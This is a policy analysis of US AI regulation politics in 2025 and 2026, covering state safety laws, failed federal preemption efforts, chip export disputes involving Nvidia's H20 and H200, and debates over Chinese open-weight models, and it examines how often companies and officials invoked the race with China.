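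Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes weakened the super PAC's other complaint, that state laws were a "patchwork". A developer that had already written a safety plan for California could use much of it in New York, so complying with the RAISE Act added far less work than complying with California's law had.

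## Federal attempts to block state AI laws

A company that fights state AI laws one at a time has to win in every state, but a single act of Congress could override them all. Republicans in Congress tried to pass one in 2025 with White House support, arguing that state rules would help China win the AI race. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the proposal, even though hardly anyone in Washington disputed that there was a race.

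The idea dates from May 2024, when Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank with some funding from Google and Amazon, proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI laws. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the proposal's path to the Senate floor.

### Who asked for it

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all asked for federal preemption of state AI laws when the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. In place of the state laws, OpenAI wanted a voluntary federal arrangement and Google wanted a national framework for frontier models. Meta wanted to override only the state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda". Amazon complained of a "growing patchwork" of rules but didn't explicitly ask for preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic didn't mention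 it.

Some companies that were silent about a moratorium on state AI laws did not oppose one. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Anthropic, suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards were ready. According to a Financial Times report that Obsolete cites, a lobbyist working for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta later pushed for the much broader moratorium in Congress. A technology lobbyist who opposed that version told Obsolete that it was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies all wanted it but feared that asking for it would look greedy.

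Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in The New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that states would lose their power to act and the country would have no national policy as a backstop. Despite his worries about China, he defended the states' role, and Anthropic had earlier supported SB 1047.

### The May hearing

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argued for light regulation at a hearing on May 8, 2025. According to the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he told four technology executives that the country that leads in AI "will shape the 21st century global order" and that the United States must choose between entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command and control policies". He promised a bill that would "prevent needless state overregulation" and "beat China".

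Cruz cited as precedent a 1998 law that he said stopped states from taxing the internet for ten years. The original ban lasted only three years, though Congress kept extending it. It was also much narrower than a ban on state AI laws would be, because it covered only taxes on internet access and taxes that singled out online commerce. States could still regulate what internet companies did.

The executives agreed with Cruz in general terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI told him it was hard to imagine how the company would comply with "50 different sets of regulation". After the hearing, Cruz said all four witnesses had agreed that heavy-handed European-style rules would be disastrous, including as a patchwork of state laws, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. But few executives would defend rules that their questioner had already called heavy-handed.

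But none of them mentioned state laws when Senator Tim Sheehy asked a more open question: what did each of them need from the government to win the race, in five words or less? Brad Smith of Microsoft wanted more electricians and broader AI education. Michael Intrator of the data center company CoreWeave wanted it to be easier to build large things, and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD wanted policies to help companies "run faster". Altman asked for help with the supply chain and "sensible policy", which might include preemption.

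Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to beat China. She warned that if the United States moved slowly it would face "another Huawei", a Chinese company whose equipment spread worldwide before Washington objected. But she wanted to win partly by having the government develop technical standards for AI. Seven weeks later she helped write the amendment that killed the moratorium.

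### From the House to the Senate

On May 22 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which had attracted little public discussion. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it. The argument about China can't have persuaded members to support the ban if they didn't know about it.

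The ban was harder to pass in the Senate, because Republicans wanted to pass the bill by a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is reserved for budget matters. To make the ban qualify, Cruz turned it into a condition on $500 million of new broadband money. His committee titled its fact sheet "Investing In AI and Beating China in the AI Race". The fact sheet didn't mention that a state that took any of the new money and then enforced its AI laws could also have lost its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband program.

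This was a poor way to help American AI companies compete with China. The state laws that worried them most were coming from California and New York. Either state could easily have kept its laws and turned down its share of the $500 million, which averaged only $10 million per state. The pressure was greater on poor and rural states, which regulate AI less. Montana's share of the existing program equaled 22 percent of its state budget, while New York's equaled 0.3 percent.

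Cruz's allies still presented the measure as a way to win the race. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* included a statement that state-by-state regulation was "holding back the United States in the global AI race against China". The American Edge Project, a lobbying group that Meta funds, told Punchbowl News that it was spending seven figures on cable and digital advertising for the moratorium. Its recent advertisements showed American manufacturers who use AI, one of whom said, "we can't let China get the upper hand."

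Small manufacturers were sympathetic messengers, but the advertisements confused businesses that use AI with companies that build it. A factory that uses AI to inspect parts is part of the contest over economic growth, but Meta was concerned with rules for companies that build AI and run social networks. Few of those rules would affect a machine shop in Ohio.

### How the compromise collapsed

By late June, the moratorium was at risk in the Senate. The Texas Tribune (2025) named Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as the most ardent Republican opponents there. If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the moratorium, four Republican votes would give them a majority.

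Cruz therefore negotiated with Blackburn, who represents Tennessee. They agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But a law was exempt only if it didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics said this would leave judges to decide which laws were exempt. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the 1996 law that shields websites from lawsuits over what users post.

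Cruz warned that removing the provision would be a gift to China, according to the headline in The Daily BS (2025), but the examples he gave there were about American politics. He complained that Colorado's AI law "turns AI into the left's DEI police" and that California's legislature had passed a bill that would have crippled American AI. That bill, SB 1047, was a weak example of harm from state laws because Governor Newsom had vetoed it. No state had yet enacted a law on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. Newsom signed one, SB 53, three months after the Senate vote.

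Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than a day. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reprints her statement that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She joined Cantwell's effort to remove it, and the Senate voted after 4 a.m. on July 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

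The moratorium had more support than the 99 to 1 vote shows, and the margin was probably a handful of votes before the compromise collapsed. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also thought it had looked as if it might survive only hours earlier. Once the compromise collapsed, the senators who had supported it had no reason to vote for a measure that was going to fail and that parents and governors opposed.

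Cruz blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups", among others, who he said "hated the moratorium" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). He left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed it. China may well have preferred American companies to face more rules, but nothing suggests that it changed a vote, whereas Blackburn did, for reasons to do with Tennessee.

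### Why China was not enough

Forty state attorneys general from both parties warned that the moratorium would nullify laws against AI-generated explicit material, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200 state laws that it would probably override. Very few of these laws affected how quickly OpenAI or Google could train a model. The moratorium's supporters asked states to give up protections such as those against phone scams in order to beat China, but never really explained how doing so would help.

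Child safety was the hardest objection to answer. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Blackburn was also defending Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the country music industry had championed to stop AI from copying singers' voices without permission.

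Republican governors objected to losing their own power. Seventeen of them opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy, and their leader was Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. Ron DeSantis of Florida pointed to child safety laws he had signed. A supporter of states' rights could accept everything Cruz said about China and still think that Congress should not block state AI laws, especially when it was offering no federal rules instead.

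Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, opposed the moratorium even though he accepted the concern about China. In a post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, he recognized the risks of "both overregulation at home and competition from China" but objected that the moratorium still endangered Tennessee's laws.

Distrust of technology companies added to the opposition. Blackburn and Hawley had attacked the companies for years, and the request for a ten-year exemption from state AI laws confirmed their suspicions. The companies may also have asked for too much. A political consultant who advised the opponents told Obsolete that seeking a total ban on state AI laws made it harder for national Democrats to help the industry fight particular state bills, as Nancy Pelosi had done with SB 1047.

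The supporters had a reasonable complaint about the cost of following many different laws. Garrison Lovely, who wrote the Obsolete article, asked them for examples of state AI laws that contradicted each other, so that obeying one meant breaking another. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, replied that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI. Sorting through those definitions would be expensive for a small company, but having different definitions is not a contradiction, and a large company can usually follow the strictest rule everywhere.

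### Opponents who turned the argument round

Some opponents used China as an argument for regulation. Lovely pointed to China's stricter rules for its own companies. In June 2025 Chinese chatbots switched off image recognition during the national college entrance exams to prevent cheating, and Chinese labs kept catching up anyway. This is a good reply to the claim that any restriction is fatal, but a weaker one to Altman's complaint, because Chinese companies mostly answer to one national government rather than 50 state legislatures.

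Greene made a different argument in July 2025, after the White House published its AI Action Plan, writing that competing with China does not mean becoming like China by threatening states' rights. If the reason for winning is to protect American self-government, then taking decisions away from elected state legislatures weakens some of that self-government. A hawk could answer that Congress is elected too, and that the Constitution lets it override state laws. That answer would better support a federal law that sets its own AI rules than one that only blocks state rules.

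Cantwell argued after the vote that removing the moratorium would make it easier to agree on a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership." The moratorium's supporters argued almost the opposite. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, told Axios that without a national approach, red tape would bury American innovation and "China will be the one that benefits." Both wanted the United States to win, so appealing to that goal could not settle their disagreement.

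### The defense bill

Cruz revived a smaller part of his program in September 2025 with the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he said the bill put the country on course for "beating China in the AI race". The bill did not override state laws, but Cruz still wanted to. At a hearing that month, he asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, why the administration considered laws such as California's and Colorado's a threat. Kratsios replied that a patchwork of state rules was "anti-innovation".

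In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. Trump urged them to, warning on social media that China would otherwise easily catch up in the AI race. The leaders dropped the idea in early December after governors and state attorneys general again objected, joined by several Republicans in Congress. Congress passed the bill that month without preemption, though it included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, as Tech Policy Press reported.

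The failure to pass preemption in the defense bill is in some ways better evidence of the China argument's limits than the 99–1 vote. China was an odd subject for a tax bill, but members of Congress expect to discuss it when they write a defense bill, which they are under great pressure to pass. The argument should have had its best chance there. There was no separate vote on preemption, so nobody knows how close it came to passing.

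### What the president could do alone

Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. It describes the United States as being "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and says that American companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation in order to win. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Trump used this one to make state laws more expensive to keep:

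- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of the state laws it considered most burdensome.
- States with such laws could lose access to broadband money left over after they had paid for their networks.
- White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws but spare those on child safety, among others.

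The broadband condition was much like the one the Senate had removed five months earlier. The exception for child safety was a concession to the people who had defeated the moratorium, but it applied only to the bill that Trump wanted from Congress.

Using the argument about China, the companies got through executive action part of what they could not get by a vote. The president could act without winning over Blackburn or 17 governors, as long as he agreed with the argument or with advisers such as David Sacks who made it. He had already been making it himself. Similarly, with the Action Plan, the companies did best with officials who already agreed with them.

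The task force was less useful than a federal law would have been, though. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the court suspended enforcement while the case continued. That was a victory for companies that had to comply with the law. But the department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it would push companies to adjust results by demographic group while exempting diversity programs. The federal government could use the race with China to justify setting up the task force, but it needed a different argument in court.

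The order also failed to stop the laws that matter most to frontier developers. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, and Illinois followed in 2026 with its own frontier safety law, SB 315. The threat of lawsuits may have discouraged legislators in other states from introducing bills, though nobody can count how many. A consultant told Obsolete that the original purpose of the campaign for preemption was to make state lawmakers wonder whether their work would last.

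### Leading the Future

The companies and their investors also tried to change who sat in Congress. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which may spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supported a single national AI policy. That November, while House leaders were considering the defense bill, a related group announced a $10 million campaign for such a policy.

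This super PAC invoked China when it targeted Alex Bores over the RAISE Act, but its ads to Democratic voters in his district attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which sells software to the immigration authorities. The group evidently thought these voters cared more about immigration raids than about losing a race to China.

AI companies also funded the other side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and candidates who favor them.

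The super PAC Leading the Future wanted a Congress that would override state AI laws. The number of races its candidates won is a poor measure of its success, because a super PAC can choose candidates who were going to win anyway. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, and a month later the three main bills on frontier AI would all have left stronger state laws in place. The group's spending may have made some members of Congress more cautious about regulating AI, but it had not yet led Congress to override state laws.

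### What the 2026 bills would do to state law

By then, members of Congress were offering concessions in exchange for preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) says the debate changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. Before that, he writes, the White House had mostly dismissed national security risks from AI and focused on blocking state safety laws.

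| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Five-year pause tied to broadband money, with exemptions | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on rules about developing models | Safety audits twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Overrides laws on catastrophic risk only | Licensed outside evaluators |
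| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks, September 2026 | Overrides them, with the scope unpublished | Duty of care, power to block models |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Overrides frontier safety laws and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Outside evaluators without licenses |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER Acts, late 2026 | Leaves stronger state laws in place | A new regulator, power to block models |

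Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious offer on June 4, when they published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing", though he later championed a moratorium on state laws with no federal rules to replace them. The new draft would have replaced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with federal requirements, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Developers that broke the rules could have owed up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft's audit requirements and its main restrictions on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* explains.

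Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it blocked too many state laws. The Information Technology Industry Council, an industry group, praised it. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the group's nonprofit arm had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives from Google, Nvidia and other companies, and that the draft came out four days after they returned. At 269 pages, the draft is too long to have been written in those four days, so the trip is better evidence that the companies wanted to influence what happened to it next than that they helped write it.

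Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would have overridden state laws only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules covered, and left child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing to the states. According to a release from Trahan's office, this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. The bill also fit the argument about China much better than the moratorium had. If any state laws slow the US in the race, they are the ones for frontier developers, which the bill would have replaced while leaving laws on phone scams in place.

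Cruz's position changed the most. In May 2025 he told his committee that the country could not allow regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", to choke innovation, and compared official guidance documents to a wolf in sheep's clothing. By September 2026 he was negotiating with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says the bill would also override state laws.

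Chinese models were closer to American ones in 2026 than when Cruz gave his speech about beating China. If fear of China had been his main reason for opposing regulation, he should have become more opposed to it. He may have become more worried about biological and nuclear threats, which he said the talks were about. Or he may have accepted federal rules in exchange for preemption, since he had already learned that the Senate would not pass preemption on its own.

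Anthropic proposed a similar trade in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress and Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would override the same three state safety laws and leave child safety laws alone. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks. The draft was consistent with Amodei's 2025 complaint that the moratorium had no federal plan behind it, but Hashim argues that its plan was weak. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules once the state laws were gone. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

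By December the leading bills had dropped the trade. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and finds that none of them overrides stronger state laws. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat and one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it left room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards. A company would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter ones in California or New York, so the patchwork that Altman complained about would remain.

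None of these bills was close to becoming law. Maloy was the only Republican backing any of them, and Obernolte had not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. Republicans could still insist on preemption in return for their votes, but companies could no longer count on the White House to keep regulation light while they waited. According to Hashim and colleagues, Schiff's requirement that developers get approval before releasing an advanced model would in effect write into law what the Trump administration was already doing.

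## Chip exports and Chinese models: companies citing China on both sides

Most of the large AI companies wanted similar things in the fights over state laws, so it was hard to tell how far their talk about China simply followed their interests. Trade restrictions are a better test, because a rule that costs one American company money often helps another. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, says the United States will win by selling to China, while Anthropic says selling those chips to China could make the United States lose.

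### Denial and dependence

Anthropic argues that the United States should deny China compute for the next few years. Many Biden officials agreed. According to Transformer, they became worried after ChatGPT's release that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and they saw limiting China's access to chips as the best way to slow it down. Dario Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first.

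Nvidia and David Sacks want the whole world, including China, to depend on American technology. They argue that a Chinese lab that buys Nvidia chips will write its software for those chips, and that Huawei will lose revenue that would have helped it make better chips.

Both theories could be right, but over different periods. Suppose China makes 100 units of computing power this year and could buy another 100 each year from American companies. Suppose also that its own output grows by 50 percent a year without American chips, but by only 30 percent with them. With American sales, China gets 200 units instead of 100 in the first year and 269 instead of 225 in the third, but 320 instead of 338 in the fourth. Someone who expects the race to end within three years should refuse to sell, while someone who expects a long contest for markets might agree to. The two sides do differ on timing, since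 Amodei thinks very powerful AI may be close and several officials on Sacks's side doubt it.

Each company's theory also suits its business. Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells in China. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and needs large numbers of chips, including Nvidia's, so export controls weaken its rivals and may leave more chips for it. Sacks's theory suits his investments less well, since one of them, Amazon, was on the other side in the biggest fight over chip exports.

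### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the Biden administration's export controls. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none. When the White House asked for advice on AI in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American hardware.

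Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration called the decision "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick told CNBC that the United States would sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". This was a fair summary of the theory behind the policy, but talking about addiction on television was unwise because many Chinese remember how Britain forced their country to accept opium. Chinese officials told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips.

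So the theory works only if China agrees to become dependent. Denying China the chips has problems too. Phenomenal World calls DeepSeek's success a catch-22 for export controls, because DeepSeek either managed without the banned chips or got them anyway. But the controls could also have slowed Chinese companies without stopping them. Tencent said in November 2025 that a chip shortage was holding back its cloud business, according to a Reuters story summarized in chipbriefing's *Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic support chip export control bill*.

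### The GAIN AI Act

In September 2025 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to limit these sales by amending the annual defense bill. The text of their GAIN AI Act is in the Congressional Record (2025). Before a company could get a license to sell advanced chips to China, it would have had to:

1. publish the price and quantity of the planned sale;
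2. give American customers at least 15 business days to buy the chips on the same terms;
3. certify that it had no backlog of American orders for those chips or comparable ones, and that it did not expect the sale to cause one;
4. certify that it was not offering foreign customers a better deal.

While chips were scarce, this procedure would have worked much like a ban, because a company with even one American customer waiting for a comparable chip could not have made the third promise. Once American customers had all the chips they wanted, it would not have stopped any exports. That is a strange way to deal with a military threat, since a chip that helps the Chinese army is just as dangerous when American start-ups have plenty of their own. A nonbinding passage went further and said the Commerce Department should deny all export licenses for the most powerful chips.

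The binding part of the act was mostly a benefit for companies that buy chips, and some of the biggest buyers supported it.

| Organization | Position on the act | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against | Sells chips to China |
| Microsoft | For, publicly | Buys Nvidia's chips |
| Amazon | For, privately | Buys Nvidia's chips and makes its own |
| Anthropic | For | Needs chips and competes with Chinese labs |
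| Google | None | Makes its own AI chips |
| Meta | None | Buys Nvidia's chips |

These positions come from a Wall Street Journal story retold in Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). The companies' interests explain most of the positions, though not Meta's silence. Amazon and Microsoft belonged to the Information Technology Industry Council, which had opposed stronger export controls, but they supported this one, which would have given them priority in buying Nvidia's chips. That is better evidence of self-interest than anything they argued about China.

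Both sides argued about China. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that Banks told the podcaster Steve Bannon the act would stop exports to China while Americans were still waiting for the same chips. In *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren said that Americans should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, disputed the idea that selling chips to China does not hurt American customers.

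Sacks urged Republican senators to drop the GAIN AI Act. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* reports his warning that China was quickly learning to do without American chips, and that the United States might lose the race if its companies couldn't sell more widely. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* quotes him as fearing that in five years poorer countries would be running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's machines. That worry is reasonable for countries like Malaysia or Brazil, but it is a weaker argument for selling chips to China itself.

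In a statement printed in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025), Nvidia said its foreign sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything". It accused the act's supporters of trying to overturn President Trump's AI Action Plan, and called an earlier Biden export rule "doomer science fiction".

The Senate added the act to its defense bill in October, in a package of amendments it considered uncontroversial. The House version did not include it, as Brookings notes, and negotiators left it out of the final bill in December. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* calls this a major win for Nvidia and reports that the White House had lobbied on the company's side.

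On December 3, Huang met Trump and members of Congress. According to Tom's Hardware, he also told the members that different AI rules in different states would hold back progress. He got what he wanted on chips but not on state laws, because the same defense bill left out preemption as well as the act. The White House had supported Nvidia's position on both issues. The simplest explanation for the different outcomes is that it is easier to keep a provision out of a bill than to add one.

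### The H200

Later that December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. In January 2026, the government began considering applications one by one. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Huang had lobbied for months beforehand. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, which gave it a financial interest in the sales too.

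The Commerce Department approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But Beijing limited imports because it wanted to rely less on American technology. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, while several of China's biggest internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

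This fits neither theory well. Beijing turned down much of the dependence that Sacks and Huang had offered it. But it also turned down chips that hawks considered a serious danger in Chinese hands, so either Chinese leaders were not in a hurry to reach AGI or they thought having their own chip industry was worth the delay.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips to China. Huang had resigned the week before amid a personal scandal, and his interim successor, Colette Kress, gave no reason for the halt. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue.

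The Commerce Department had just issued a rule that could cost Nvidia far more. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centers, and the rule requires a license for chips going to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licenses for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but makes an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule may therefore give Microsoft and Amazon an advantage over local cloud companies in those countries.

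Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that Nvidia could lose between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-center revenue next year. Kress said overall revenue would not suffer because so many other customers were waiting for newer chips. If she is right, the rule will cost Nvidia much less than the estimate implies. Her answer also partly supports Banks and Warren's claim that Americans were waiting for chips, though customers waiting for the newest chips might not want an H200.

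In a press release, the department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), calls the chips "super intelligence" technology and states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This is an odd thing for a bureau to announce about its own rule, and it suggests that the Trump administration was still divided over which theory to follow. By then the United States had, within 20 months, blocked the H20, allowed it, allowed the H200 and restricted foreign data centers, each time in order to beat China.

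### Chinese models in American products

The argument over Chinese models intensified when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling it from an American model. Some officials wanted to restrict the use of Chinese models. The Commerce Department had considered blocking access to them the year before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026).

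Nvidia and 24 other companies answered on July 24 with an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. More than 270 organizations had signed by August 3, according to the version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers wrote that America would win by spreading AI through its factories, hospitals and farms. They also defended distillation as a common technique but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

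The letter, whose signers include Nvidia and the delivery company DoorDash, does not mention China. Nvidia constantly brought up China when it wanted to sell chips there, but a company that wants Americans to remain free to use Chinese models gains little by reminding Washington that the models are Chinese. Nvidia sells chips that can run any open-weight model, and DoorDash uses Chinese models.

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using distillation to copy American models on an "industrial" scale. The accusation deserves more weight than the American labs' complaints because the agencies don't compete with the Chinese companies, though much of the evidence must have come from the labs' records. The advisory doesn't show how much of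 China's progress came from copying. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters in November that distillation was one of several factors.

On November 20, two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into the use of Chinese models by DoorDash, Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also want the government to help build American open-weight models.

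The chairmen's announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), uses the same word as Lutnick, who had wanted China to become addicted to American chips. The chairmen feared that Americans were becoming addicted to Chinese models. The two positions are consistent, since both assume that dependence gives the supplier power. If Beijing was right to refuse Lutnick's offer, the chairmen have reason to worry too.

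### The security case

The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei. Congress heard warnings about Huawei in 2012, but small phone companies kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen expect Chinese models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, rename it and build it into other products. The House Homeland Security Committee also reports that Chinese developers sell at a loss with state support, and that some have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate licenses.

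The comparison is only partly right. Moonshot can't switch off or reprice a model that an American company has already downloaded and runs on its own computers under the old license. The American company would depend on China only for later versions, and it could switch to an American model if the terms got worse. Switching might take months of work, but it would be much easier than replacing thousands of radios on towers.

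The evidence on safeguards is stronger. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that government testers found one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The chairmen add that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks this autumn, in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

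These are serious dangers, but restricting what DoorDash uses would do almost nothing about them, because criminals could still download the same model. Limits on use make more sense as protection against hidden flaws. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has warned in a letter quoted by Semafor that Chinese models may contain backdoors that audits can't reliably find, though he did not claim that anyone had found one. Even a small chance of a backdoor is a good reason to keep a model out of a power plant's control system, where a failure could be disastrous and a better-understood model would cost little more. It is a much weaker reason to keep the model out of a travel-booking service.

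### Who would gain from limits

Critics object that such limits would protect American AI companies from cheaper rivals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that big American labs are warning of danger just as Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. Suppose an American model costs twice as much as a Chinese one that does the job nearly as well. If a company spending $10 million a year on the Chinese model could no longer use it, the company would have to pay another $10 million a year, mostly to an American AI developer.

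Much of the suspicion has fallen on Anthropic, the best-known company that did not sign the July letter. Amodei replied in a company post that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He wanted to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The third would also apply to Anthropic, but would probably be harder on developers of open-weight models, who can't fix a dangerous model after releasing it.

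OpenAI and Google also sell closed models and would gain from a ban, but both signed the letter against restrictions after the first day. Their signatures are evidence against the idea that the American labs all favor protection, although signing a general letter is easy and doesn't stop a company from supporting narrower limits later.

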